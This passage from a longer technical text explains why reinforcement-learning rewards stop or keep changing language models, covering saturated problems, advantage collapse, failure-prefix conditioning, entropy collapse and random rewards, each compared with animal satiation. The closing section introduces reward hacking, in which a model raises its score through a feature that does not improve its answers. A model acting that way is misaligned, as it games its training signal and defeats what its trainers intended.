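where the sums run over all possible answers y. Nothing in this calculation refers to how much reward the model has had. The reward stops changing the model because a model can't give correct answers more often than always.

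The average push is also small when p is close to 0, because the model rarely produces a correct answer, even though a single one would have a very large effect. A hungry rat that almost never finds the lever is in much the same position.

### Throwing out the solved problems

Solved problems waste computation because the model has to write all its answers before anyone knows that it can't learn from them. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "advantage collapse" for any group of answers with equal scores, whether all correct or all wrong. The researchers trained models from Qwen2.5, an open family made by Alibaba, on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, and between 28 and 45 percent of groups collapsed. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15.2 percent of groups were all correct and 24.8 percent were all wrong,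 so fewer than half of the collapsed groups came from problems the model had solved.

In 245 training runs, models with more collapsed groups in the first 100 steps tended to end with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.785). But the runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, any of which could affect both collapse and accuracy. The correlation is useful as an early warning, but it is weak evidence that collapse lowers accuracy.

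A common remedy is dynamic sampling, which comes from a variant of GRPO called DAPO. It discards groups in which every answer gets the same score and tries more problems until it has a full batch. In an experiment by He and colleagues, dynamic sampling raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 65.0 to 68.3 percent but required 1.8 times as many rollouts. Discarding the groups without replacing them gave 67.1 percent. In Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *P²O*, however, a model trained with DAPO on 5,000 hard problems averaged 51.6 percent on six tests, against 54.8 for plain GRPO. DAPO includes other changes to GRPO, so that comparison doesn't isolate dynamic sampling. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, object to the waste from discarding groups, which is worst for small models that fail most of their problems.

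Dynamic sampling replaces solved problems with unsolved ones, so it doesn't show whether a model can still learn from the solved ones. Verma thinks it usually can't. When a model can already do most of a task and its score levels off, Verma advises trainers to count the run as a success, because reward has by then strengthened nearly everything the model was capable of. Kim and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that solves a problem 95 percent of the time can still learn from its mistakes, which rarely come up in ordinary training.

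### Starting from the model's own mistakes

To find such mistakes, Kim and colleagues had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer 7,500 problems 128 times each. The problems came from the training set of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The model never failed on 2,455 of them and solved another 2,898 at most 120 times. It solved the remaining 2,147 between 121 and 127 times, so these were saturated but had at least one recorded failure. Training used groups of 16 rollouts per problem. At those success rates, between 41 and 88 percent of the groups for a given problem would contain no mistakes.

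For each of the 2,147 problems, Kim and colleagues took one wrong answer and cut it off after the first 10 percent, the first 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. The model then completed each fragment 32 times. Longer fragments generally made it harder for the model to reach the right answer. For each problem, they chose the fragment that brought the model's success rate closest to one half. During training, the model saw the problem followed by this fragment and had to continue from there. They call this method failure-prefix conditioning. The reward was still 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

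They compared the result with several other ways of training the same model. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Training problems | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 saturated problems | 40.7 |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| The 2,147 saturated problems, each with a failed beginning | 44.5 |

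Ordinary training on the saturated problems achieved almost nothing, as the formula predicts. Adding the failed beginnings made the same problems about as useful as new ones. The half-point lead over new problems probably means little, because the score for new problems rose to 44.4 when Kim and colleagues allowed longer answers in that training, and their method scored 44.3 when they counted the failed beginning toward the length limit.

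The exact success rate mattered little. Fragments that brought it near 25 or 75 percent gave average scores of 44.2 and 43.9. This fits the theory. Kim and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the relevant factor is p(1 − p), which is only a quarter smaller at those rates than at one half. Mixing in the 2,898 unsaturated problems lowered the score to 42.3, which the theory does not predict. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of those problems soon became saturated too, but they did not test this.

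The training also reduced the harm from bad beginnings on test problems. When the base model had to continue from the first 30 percent of a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 12.0 points, compared with 6.5 points for the model trained on failed beginnings. But the trained model also gained less from a good beginning, 12.1 points against 20.0 for the base model. It seems to have learned to rely less on its early reasoning, whether right or wrong. These results come from one small model working on mathematics.

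These results are hard to explain as a loss of appetite. A sated rat does not become hungry when an experimenter puts it in the wrong arm of a maze. The failed beginnings lowered the model's chance of success without changing its reward history or the reward itself, and the model immediately began learning from the reward again.

### Other ways to get a signal back

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tried a wider range of remedies. They trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on about 4,300 MATH problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. Some remedies rephrased the problems or added irrelevant information to them. Others changed how the model wrote its answers, added a second score to the reward, or altered the calculation of the advantage. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics,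 reasoning and instruction following.

| What changed | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Problem: irrelevant information | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Problem: rephrasing | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Answers: more random choice of tokens | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Answers: two deliberately wrong ones per group | **31.53** | **41.22** |
| Reward: added score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
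| Reward: added score for sound reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Reward: added score for originality | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Advantage: two imaginary zeros per group | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Advantage: three imaginary zeros per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Plain GRPO improved the larger model by three points, which may be because the model didn't always solve the training problems. The filter kept problems that the model answered correctly eight times out of eight, but a problem with a true success rate of 95 percent passes that test about two times in three. The model can still learn from its failures on such problems later in training.

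Many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues repeated only two of the methods, both on the smaller model. The gap between those two looks real, since in three runs plain GRPO scored between 28.93 and 29.74 and the method with deliberately wrong answers scored between 31.54 and 32.70.

Results from different laboratories can also conflict. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *Too Correct to Learn* that, with Qwen3-4B, their method for making answers more varied beat GRPO by 15.1 points on AIME 2025, a high-school competition. When Yang and colleagues used the method to train the same model on only solved problems, it scored 10.73 on that competition, against 27.40 with GRPO.

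Yang and colleagues obtained the deliberately wrong answers by instructing the model, in the prompt for two of the eight answers, to solve the problem like a student with one plausible misconception and to end with an incorrect result. The checking program gave these answers 0, so the group again contained successes and failures. The method also improved on plain GRPO by 1.81 to 3.09 points when only some of the training problems were saturated. On a third model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the gain was only 0.66 points.

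Unequal scores alone were not enough to improve performance. In one variant, Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one. The average scores fell to 27.70 and 33.38, lower than with no training. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it presumably made the correct reasoning in these solutions less probable along with the wrong final answer.

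### The same push for every answer

The imaginary zeros are the most informative of these remedies, because they restore the size of the advantage without giving the algorithm any new answers to compare. The method is called zero-padding. When all G answers in a group are correct, the algorithm adds k scores of 0 that belong to no answer, and then computes the mean and standard deviation as usual. Each correct answer gets an advantage of

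A = √( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

This grows with k, and Yang and colleagues tested several values on Qwen3-4B:

| Zeros added to a group of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 0 | 38.74 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.87 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.36 |

Every version did worse than plain GRPO, and two did clearly worse than no training. Yet the advantages were ordinary in size. By the same formula, when a group contains six correct answers and two deliberately wrong ones, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.54, about the same as with three imaginary zeros. After training, the model scored 41.22 with the real wrong answers and 35.87 with the imaginary zeros. Training with real wrong answers could also make those answers less probable.

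Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or by drawing a diagram, both methods always work, and it uses algebra 70 percent of the time. If every answer has the same advantage A, each algebraic solution raises the log-odds of algebra by 0.3 × A, and each diagram lowers them by 0.7 × A. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 × A − 0.3 × 0.7 × A, which is zero. A particular batch will contain slightly more or less than 70 percent algebra, so the model does change, but in a random direction. A larger advantage makes these random changes larger, but their average is still zero.

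The cancellation is exact only if the model never fails. If it sometimes does, rewarding the groups where it happened not to fail favors right answers over wrong ones on average. The effect is small. In the two-answer case, with a success rate of 0.99, two imaginary zeros add an average push of about 0.004, compared with 0.026 from groups that contain a real mistake. At a success rate of 0.9, they add about 0.02.

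This may be why the method sometimes helps. The smaller Qwen3 model did slightly better with zero-padding. A similar method used by He and colleagues adds imaginary scores spaced between 0 and 1. They trained on problems that their models often failed, and when they applied the method only to groups that were all correct, average accuracy over five runs rose from 58.6 to 60.8 percent.

### Training on a single problem

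One well-known result seems to contradict all this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model in separate runs, each on a single problem. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, and the model answered each copy eight times. With the best single problem, accuracy on a test of 500 MATH problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and the average on six tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results (73.6 and 35.9 percent).

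The model was solving the one problem it was trained on nearly every time before the 100th step, but its scores on other problems kept rising. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. When the training problem was about wind pressure on a sail, the average test score rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem about a circle, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of gibberish in several languages, yet its answers to test problems remained readable and mostly correct.

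Much of the total gain came from the model learning to put its final answer in a box, as the instructions asked. At first it failed to do this about 40 percent of the time, often because it repeated itself and never finished. By step 60 of training on the sail problem, it boxed its answer 97 percent of the time, and accuracy on the 500 test problems had risen from 36.0 to 69.8 percent. The next 1,800 steps raised accuracy to 74.0 percent. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correct format alone, and accuracy reached 65.0 percent.

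The later gains depended on the model continuing to make mistakes. The training included a small bonus for varied output, which kept the success rate slightly below 100 percent. When seven answers in a group are correct and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, so a rare mistake has a large effect. At a success rate of 99.5 percent, the 1,024 answers in each step would include about five mistakes. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150 and ended 2.3 points lower on average.

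This case still fits the formula, because p never quite reached 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages the model to try new ways of answering, and the solved problem acts as a check because the reward penalizes any that make the model get that problem wrong. Their hypothesis doesn't explain why the changes that go unpenalized should help on other problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) later found much less improvement after saturation in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained the same model on eight problems and counted it as saturated once its average reward came within 1 percent of its maximum, which took 302 steps. Accuracy on the 500 test problems rose by 29.7 points before then and by at most 1.5 points afterward. Part of the disagreement may come from how saturation is defined, since a model that counts as saturated at step 100 by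 one standard may still be learning by another. But both results suggest that most of the learning happens while the model still fails fairly often.

Rahman and colleagues also found that models differ greatly in how fast they saturate. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters saturated after 55 steps and had gained only 10.8 points on the same test. They found that it was memorizing the training problems and reaching correct answers by reasoning that did not support them, so comparing it to an animal with a small appetite would be misleading. When they first trained a Llama model on worked examples of reasoning, it learned more that carried over to other problems and took longer to saturate, because it had learned a better way to get reward.

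### Satiation or full expectation?

Saturation easily passes the effect test, since a correct answer's advantage depends on how often the model already succeeds.

Saturation fails the supply test. The models of Kim and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues could already solve the saturated problems before these experimenters had given them any reward, whereas a rat becomes sated by eating. Past reward can contribute to saturation by teaching the model to solve more problems. In one run, Yang and colleagues found that 443 more problems had become saturated by step 80. But reward for a correct answer to a harder problem in the same batch still has its full effect. Some satiety in animals is specific to one food, so one could treat each problem as a separate food. The failed beginnings make that difficult, because they restored the reward's effect on the same problems.

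Withholding the reward for a time would not restore its effect either. Suppose a trainer gave correct answers to a solved problem a score of 0 for a thousand rounds. Under GRPO, eight scores of 0 give every answer an advantage of zero, just as eight scores of 1 do, so the model would go on solving the problem as before if nothing else in the training affected it. When the reward returned, it would have no more effect than it did at the start. By contrast, a rat whose lever stopped delivering food would quit pressing long before a thousand rounds, and it would be hungry when the food returned.

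PPO would behave differently, because its second network would gradually learn to predict 0. The first rewards after the break would then get a positive advantage because the prediction had fallen, though this could easily be mistaken for an effect of deprivation. If all the answers were still correct, their advantages would be equal and the resulting updates would average to zero.

On the behavior test, saturation has the opposite effect from satiety. A sated rat presses the lever less, while a model saturated on a problem gives the rewarded answer almost every time. Because it already does so, rewarding that answer no longer changes the model.

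The expectation test offers a better comparison. A model that always solves a problem resembles the hungry rat that fully expects its meal, since the group's average score predicts the reward perfectly. But expectation can't be the whole explanation, because the average push is zero at p = 1 even when the algorithm subtracts no expected score. Zero-padding provides further evidence. Adding two imaginary zeros lowers the expected score from 1 to 0.8, so every correct answer counts as better than expected. If full expectation were the only obstacle, this should have restored useful learning, but it made the larger model's results worse. Real failures helped because the algorithm could then make some answers less probable and others more probable.

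One result still leaves open a slight possibility of satiation. After 600 steps of training on failed beginnings, Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the improved model and again chose fragments that gave it about an even chance of success. Correct answers should therefore have had roughly the same advantages as in the first round. But the second round added only half a point to the average score, after a gain of 3.9 points in the first. The model had already received a great deal of reward, and it apparently learned less from more of it, even though its chance of success was about the same. The more likely reason is that the first round had already corrected the easiest mistakes. Average test scores are also a poor measure of how strongly a reward affects the answers that earn it. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to keep the model from earning rewards for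 a while, without teaching it anything else, and see whether the next round worked better.

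## Loss of variety in a model's answers during training

A model learns from reward only when some of its answers score better than others, but its answers tend to become more alike during training.

Researchers track this loss of variety with entropy. Suppose a model partway through a solution will write either "so" or "but" next, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If training raises the log-odds of "so" by 0.5, its probability rises to 0.87 and the entropy falls to 0.56 bits. If training instead raises the log-odds of "but" by the same amount, the probability of "so" falls to 0.71 and the entropy rises to 0.87 bits. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards the more likely word and rises when it rewards the less likely one, until the two are equally likely.

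Good models tend to be right when they are confident, so most of the reward goes to choices they were already likely to make. Entropy then falls, often so quickly that researchers call it entropy collapse.

### Which rewards reduce variety

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, put this into a formula. For a small update,

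change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

Here Δz is the change in a word's raw score, from which the model computes its probability. The covariance, weighted by the model's probabilities, is positive when more likely words get larger increases. For the push in favor of "so", the formula gives a fall of 0.16 bits, matching the exact figure. For "but", it gives a rise of 0.16 bits, while the exact figure is 0.15.

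The policy gradient changes a word's raw score, on average, by the learning rate times its probability times its advantage, so the formula becomes

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

Cui and colleagues checked this on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was a better guide to success. Using a simpler version of the measure, they found that a few tokens had far higher values than the rest. In the first training step, the top 0.02 percent averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

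They had worked out the formula to explain a pattern in earlier runs, in which they trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and programming. On average, 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The two quantities followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the equation R = b − a·exp(H), R is accuracy on problems kept out of training, H is entropy, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model and its training data. Accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy falls to zero. With invented values of 20 for a and 60 for b, a model would score 27 percent at an entropy of 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits) and could never score above 40 percent. Curves fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

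The formula is consistent with training using up entropy and reward losing its effect as entropy runs out, which would be much like satiation. It doesn't establish this, because two quantities that change together can fit a neat curve without one being used up to produce the other. Cui and colleagues also caution that other researchers have seen different patterns, and they obtained the curve only in training without any measure to protect entropy.

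Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a bonus for variety that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to around that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. So models can become more accurate without losing entropy. Low entropy also harms accuracy less than the entropy curve might suggest. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a training method that drove entropy close to zero early on, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained that way still solved 71.0 percent of a standard set of 500 MATH problems.

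### Restraining a few tokens

Cui and colleagues first tried the usual remedies. A fixed entropy bonus did little when it was small and made entropy explode when it was large. The one setting that kept entropy steady gave no better accuracy than other methods. A KL penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. They then turned to the few tokens with extreme covariance.

For each token, their two methods subtract the batch average from its log-probability and from its advantage, then multiply the two differences. Clip-Cov randomly picks some of the tokens with very high products (about 2 in every 10,000 tokens in the batch) and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest products in the update but adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from those of the model that wrote the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 32-billion-parameter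 model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 |

The gains were largest on the hardest competitions. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the better method raised the average by only 2.0 points. Cui and colleagues think the larger model had more solutions left to find once it kept exploring.

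Training with these methods can still collapse. In a long run described in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent on the MATH problems at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000, and its answers ran to the length limit.

When either method restores the effect of reward, it does so by weakening reward's influence on a very small number of words, not by giving the model less reward or making it wait.

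### The same reward after more or less imitation

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) gave the same reward training to models of similar ability but different entropy, and the resulting models were very different. This experiment is closer to the comparison between a hungry rat and a sated one.

Aphale and Liu started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model for writing programs, and trained it to imitate worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems. This step is supervised fine-tuning (the SFT of the title) and uses no reward. They saved copies of the model at points from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the examples. They then trained each copy for 400 steps with GRPO on about 1,100 other problems. The model wrote eight answers per problem, and each answer earned a reward of 2 if the program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. They repeated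 the procedure with three random seeds.

Their measure of ability was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Before the reward training, pass@64 was between 0.897 and 0.932 for all five copies, so nearly every test problem was within reach of each of them. The other figures were less alike:

| Passes through the examples | Entropy before reward training (nats) | Pass@1 before | Best pass@10 during training | Pass@10 before (larger sample) | Pass@10 after (larger sample) |
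|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

An entropy of 0.227 nats is equivalent to a choice between two words with probabilities of about 94% and 6%, and 0.120 nats to one with probabilities of about 97.4% and 2.6%. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the start of the answer, so these values are a rough guide to the variety of whole programs.

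Trainers usually choose the copy with the highest pass@1 for reward training, but here that would have been the worst choice. The copy with one epoch of supervised training had a pass@1 between 0.276 and 0.335 throughout reward training, about twice its starting level. The copy with 5.8 epochs fell from 0.187 to 0.085 by step 50 and to 0.020 by step 200.

The last two columns show a smaller gap between the two extreme copies, which scored 0.597 and 0.553 after training. These columns come from a test with 128 attempts per problem instead of 20. All five copies did worse on this test than before the reward training, so some of the difference between them may reflect how much the training harmed them rather than how much it taught them.

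Aphale and Liu trace the failure to long supervised training, which concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. When the model then attempts a problem eight times, its answers are almost the same and tend to earn the same score. Equal scores give advantages of zero, so the rewards produce no update and the model can't move toward better answers. Leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, then further reduce its ability. At a success rate of 0.020, all eight answers score the same in 85 percent of groups, and in nearly all of those groups every answer is wrong. At any rate below 0.083, all eight scores match in more than half of groups.

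The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is missing an early step. With a success rate of 0.187, only about 19 percent of groups of eight would be uniform. The real share is probably higher because problems differ in difficulty, but training still started with plenty of groups to learn from. Vanishing updates can explain why a model fails to improve, but not why its success rate fell by more than half in the first 50 steps.

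An attempted fix adds to the doubt. Aphale and Liu repeated the longest supervised training with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Entropy rose, and pass@1 rose to 0.600. At that rate, about 98 percent of groups of eight answers contain both successes and failures. Yet the best pass@10 during reward training was 0.214, the lowest of any run. Adding a KL penalty didn't help either.

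The copies also differ in more than entropy, since 5.8 passes of imitation may change a model in many ways. Across the 15 runs, better results went with higher entropy (a correlation of 0.69) and, slightly more strongly, with lower pass@1 (−0.75). The copy with 3.8 passes had more entropy than the copies with 1.9 and 2.9 but did worse than both. The amount of supervised training fairly clearly changed the effect of the reward-based training, but it is less clear that entropy was the reason.

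A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, did not show this problem. Its entropy also fell with more supervised training, from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but its best pass@10 stayed between 0.861 and 0.891, and every copy improved slightly on the larger test. It solved at least 35 percent of problems on the first attempt, well above the level at which most groups become uniform.

Here the reward's power clearly depended on the learner's prior condition. The five Qwen copies had received different amounts of practice at copying solutions. None had yet received any of the reward, so none could have had too much of it.

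### Rewards handed out at random

In the covariance formula, the effect of reward on entropy depends on which answers earn the reward. If a coin toss decides the reward, likely and unlikely answers do equally well on average, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay the same, but in practice it usually falls.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of variety to clipping. Clipping usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and stops suppressing one once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.95 can't become 20 percent more probable, so the upper limit never stops its reinforcement. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mostly cuts off reinforcement for rare tokens,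 which reduces variety, while the lower limit mostly protects rare tokens from further suppression, which preserves it.

The effect depends on how unevenly a language model distributes probability among tokens. Before reward training, one model that Park and colleagues examined assigned a single token at least 99 percent probability at 63 percent of positions. When they used random rewards to train a newly initialized network, which assigns roughly equal probability to all tokens, its entropy hardly changed.

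Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards and the usual clipping limits. Changing the limits could make it rise, even though the rewards were still drawn at random in the same way. Park and colleagues also copied a model together with its optimizer state, applied the same update to each copy with different clipping, and found that the upper limit reduced entropy while the lower limit increased it.

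True rewards also affect entropy separately from clipping. With the upper clipping limit switched off and the lower one left on, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under true ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, took only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect. Entropy still dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps.

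Random rewards can also raise test scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

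Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen's math model often reasons by writing code, and its answers are more accurate when it does. Lambert, who took part in the study, reports in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the share of answers with code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent when the model was trained with uninformative rewards.

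*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had seen the test problems during its original training. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8 percent. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They think strong models benefit because these models write few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. They agree that clipping lowers entropy but find that lower entropy is not enough to improve accuracy. Park and colleagues suspect that lower entropy is the main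 cause of the gains. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that entropy fell in all three model families, because Shao and colleagues saw large gains in only one.

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment that bears more directly on the condition of the learner. They took two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of its general training on text and one from shortly afterward, when it had trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected material. They had each checkpoint write a set of answers to arithmetic problems and assigned rewards to the answers at random. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, keeping the answers and rewards identical, with 16 runs for each combination.

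| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by mistake, so that number can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues think the later checkpoint had abilities it was not yet fully using, and that random rewards sometimes strengthened them by chance. In a separate comparison with correct rewards, two OLMo checkpoints that started at 3.5 percent reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs.

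The text of the prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and again rewarded answers at random. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent when they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but never exceeded 23 percent when they removed it.

### Practice that no longer helps

Training with correct rewards can narrow the range of a model's answers even after the model has stopped improving on new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its success rate on those problems rose from 68.69 to 77.06 percent, while its accuracy on the 500 test problems stayed near 72 percent. On two harder tests, its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1)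 rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent over the same period, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

The policy gradient narrows the choice among correct answers even when they all earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60 percent of the time, solves it with a diagram 20 percent of the time, and fails 20 percent of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.8, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. Multiplying each probability by its advantage gives the average change in that option's logit, the raw score that determines its probability: +0.12 for algebra, +0.04 for the diagram and −0.16 for the wrong answer. Algebra's lead over the diagram grows because the model uses algebra more often. This stops only when the model no longer fails,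 because every advantage is then zero.

If the diagram is the only method that works on some other problem, the model may lose the ability to solve that problem as it uses the diagram less. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that reward training let the model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but that it stopped being able to solve a larger number. They argue that a model that has solved a problem in one of eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256, so more reward for that problem can't expand the set of problems the model can solve.

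This is too neat. A problem with a true success rate of 1 percent will sometimes yield a success in eight attempts, and 256 attempts would still miss it about 8 percent of the time. But the experiments support the general point. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above that of the original model on difficult tests, and training on problems that the model solved more often lowered it. (GRPO would learn nothing from groups without a success, but a method that scores wrong answers −1 and subtracts no average can make those answers less likely.)

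The rise in training success is as important to the comparison with satiation as the loss of variety. After five passes through the same problems, rewarding the model for solving them still made it solve them more often.

### Too much variety

Training can also fail as entropy rises. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied collapses, in which the average reward suddenly fell by more than half and did not soon recover. They trained two models with 4 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen3 family and one from Google's Gemma 3, on several sets of problems, using settings they knew would lead to collapse. Entropy rose sharply in each collapse.

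To find out whether the rise contributed to the collapse, they estimated how each token's update would change entropy. When they discarded the updates that would raise it most, training stayed stable in all four combinations of model and problems. When they also discarded those that would lower it most, training collapsed sooner than with no filter. With Gemma on MATH problems, the unfiltered run began to collapse after about 500 steps and the run with both filters after about 250. Whether discarding updates stabilized training therefore depended on which ones they discarded.

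Over the ordinary range, a rat works harder for food the longer it has fasted. Entropy, a measure of the variety in a model's answers, has no such consistent relation to reward. When entropy is too low, the training algorithm lacks different answers to compare, and very high entropy can accompany a breakdown in which the model stops earning the reward.

### Lost exploration and lost appetite

A sated rat may know exactly where the food is and still not eat it. A low-entropy model has a different problem, because it may never produce the answer that would earn the reward. Low entropy does not weaken the reward itself. If the model produces one correct answer among eight, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as in a more varied model.

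The experiments pass the effect test. Mao and colleagues' experiment passes most cleanly, because both checkpoints received the same rewards for the same answers. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison between copies with high and low entropy. If Aphale and Liu's copies learned equally well from a shared set of answers, their trouble would come entirely from the answers they failed to generate.

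The loss of variety differs from hunger on the supply test. Reward training lowers entropy, and Jin and colleagues found that it falls faster on the kind of problem used in training than on other kinds, much as a rat may tire of one food before another. But supervised training also lowered entropy, without any reward, and Park and colleagues found that with the same random rewards, entropy rose or fell depending on the clipping limits. A pause in training would not restore entropy, because the weights would not change. The methods that preserve variety change how the algorithm uses the reward, while the model continues to receive it.

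On the behavior test, the difference is the opposite of the one seen in rats. A rat that has just eaten presses a lever less than a hungry one, but before reward training, Aphale and Liu's copy with the lowest entropy solved the most problems at the first attempt.

Expectation explains part of what happens. When all eight answers fail, each score equals the expected score, which is the group's average, so there is no update, just as when all eight succeed. Expectation can't explain the difference between Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints, because their answers had the same scores and the same averages. That difference came from training on 5 billion tokens of text, and neither checkpoint had been deprived of reward or given too much of it.

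## Reward hacking and the absence of satiation

When a model's answers all earn the same score, it learns nothing from the reward. But reward can also keep changing a model long after its trainers would like it to stop. When the model's answers happen to include a feature that raises the score without improving them, training keeps strengthening that feature. Earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking.

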